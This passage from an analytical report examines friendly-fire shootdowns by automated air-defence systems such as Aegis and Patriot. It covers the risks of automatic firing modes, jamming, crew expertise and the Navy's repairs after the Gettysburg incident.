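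The odds also favour automation in a large raid. When half of all tracks are missiles, the same evidence that indicated a 2% chance of an attack over Iraq indicates a 99% chance. Each automatic shot is therefore least likely to hit a friendly aircraft at the height of a raid. The risk rises as the raid ends and friendly jets return. The Gettysburg fired after the strike group had fought off drones and cruise missiles. The Aviationist cites press reports in which an official said the F-15Es went down soon after Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. According to Slayton, the F-16 lost on 4 December 2026 also went down after drone and missile threats.

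Designers could make automatic mode expire after a few minutes unless someone renews it. This might have prevented the incident of 24 March 2003, when a US F-16 fired at a Patriot radar whose crew had taken cover and left the system on automatic. But the mode could also lapse during an attack while the crew was busy.

Another objection is that shared tracks, outside approval and calls from pilots all need working communications, which an enemy will try to jam. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers jamming the strongest argument for autonomy, and also the situation in which a mistake is hardest to stop. The Cove suggests that an isolated battery should have stricter rules for firing, since it knows less about what is in the air. Stricter rules would have been right in the Tornado case. But an isolated battery also can't count on anyone else to protect it, so these rules are most dangerous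 for the crews who would have to follow them.

Expertise may be harder to acquire than equipment. According to The Cove, crews are likely to need several years on a system like NASAMS before they know when to reject its recommendations. The Australian Army would have to keep people in the same job longer than its normal career pattern allows.

### Repairs since the Gettysburg shootdown

The Navy has spent more than $55 million, roughly the price of one new F/A-18, on repairs to Aegis and has started 15 training initiatives. A Navy official told TWZ in December 2025 that the service was still "on a path" to clearing the backlog of software faults.

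Fast software updates alone did not prevent the shootdown. In March 2024, nine months before the Gettysburg fired, Eckstein (2024) reported in *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* that the Navy and Lockheed Martin had already developed and fielded updates for destroyers in the Red Sea. Those updates were for shooting down Houthi missiles and drones, which is a different problem from recognising friendly aircraft.

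Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some of the blame for failing to assess how much risk had built up from poor equipment and inexperienced crews. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, advised the Navy to share the report with dozens of units and commands so that they could change their practices. But Air Force Times notes that the public version hides many of the report's conclusions and that it remains unclear how the Navy will prevent a repeat. Some of the aircrew, upset that nobody seemed to be correcting the problem, had already described the incident to squadron mates, and their accounts reached social media.

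There is still no good public evidence that the repairs work. The Navy has not published misidentification rates from before and after them, and shootdowns are so rare that a period without one proves little. The friendly-fire losses of 2026 aren't evidence either way, because Central Command attributes one incident to Kuwaiti air defences and the other to a US aircraft, not to a Navy ship.
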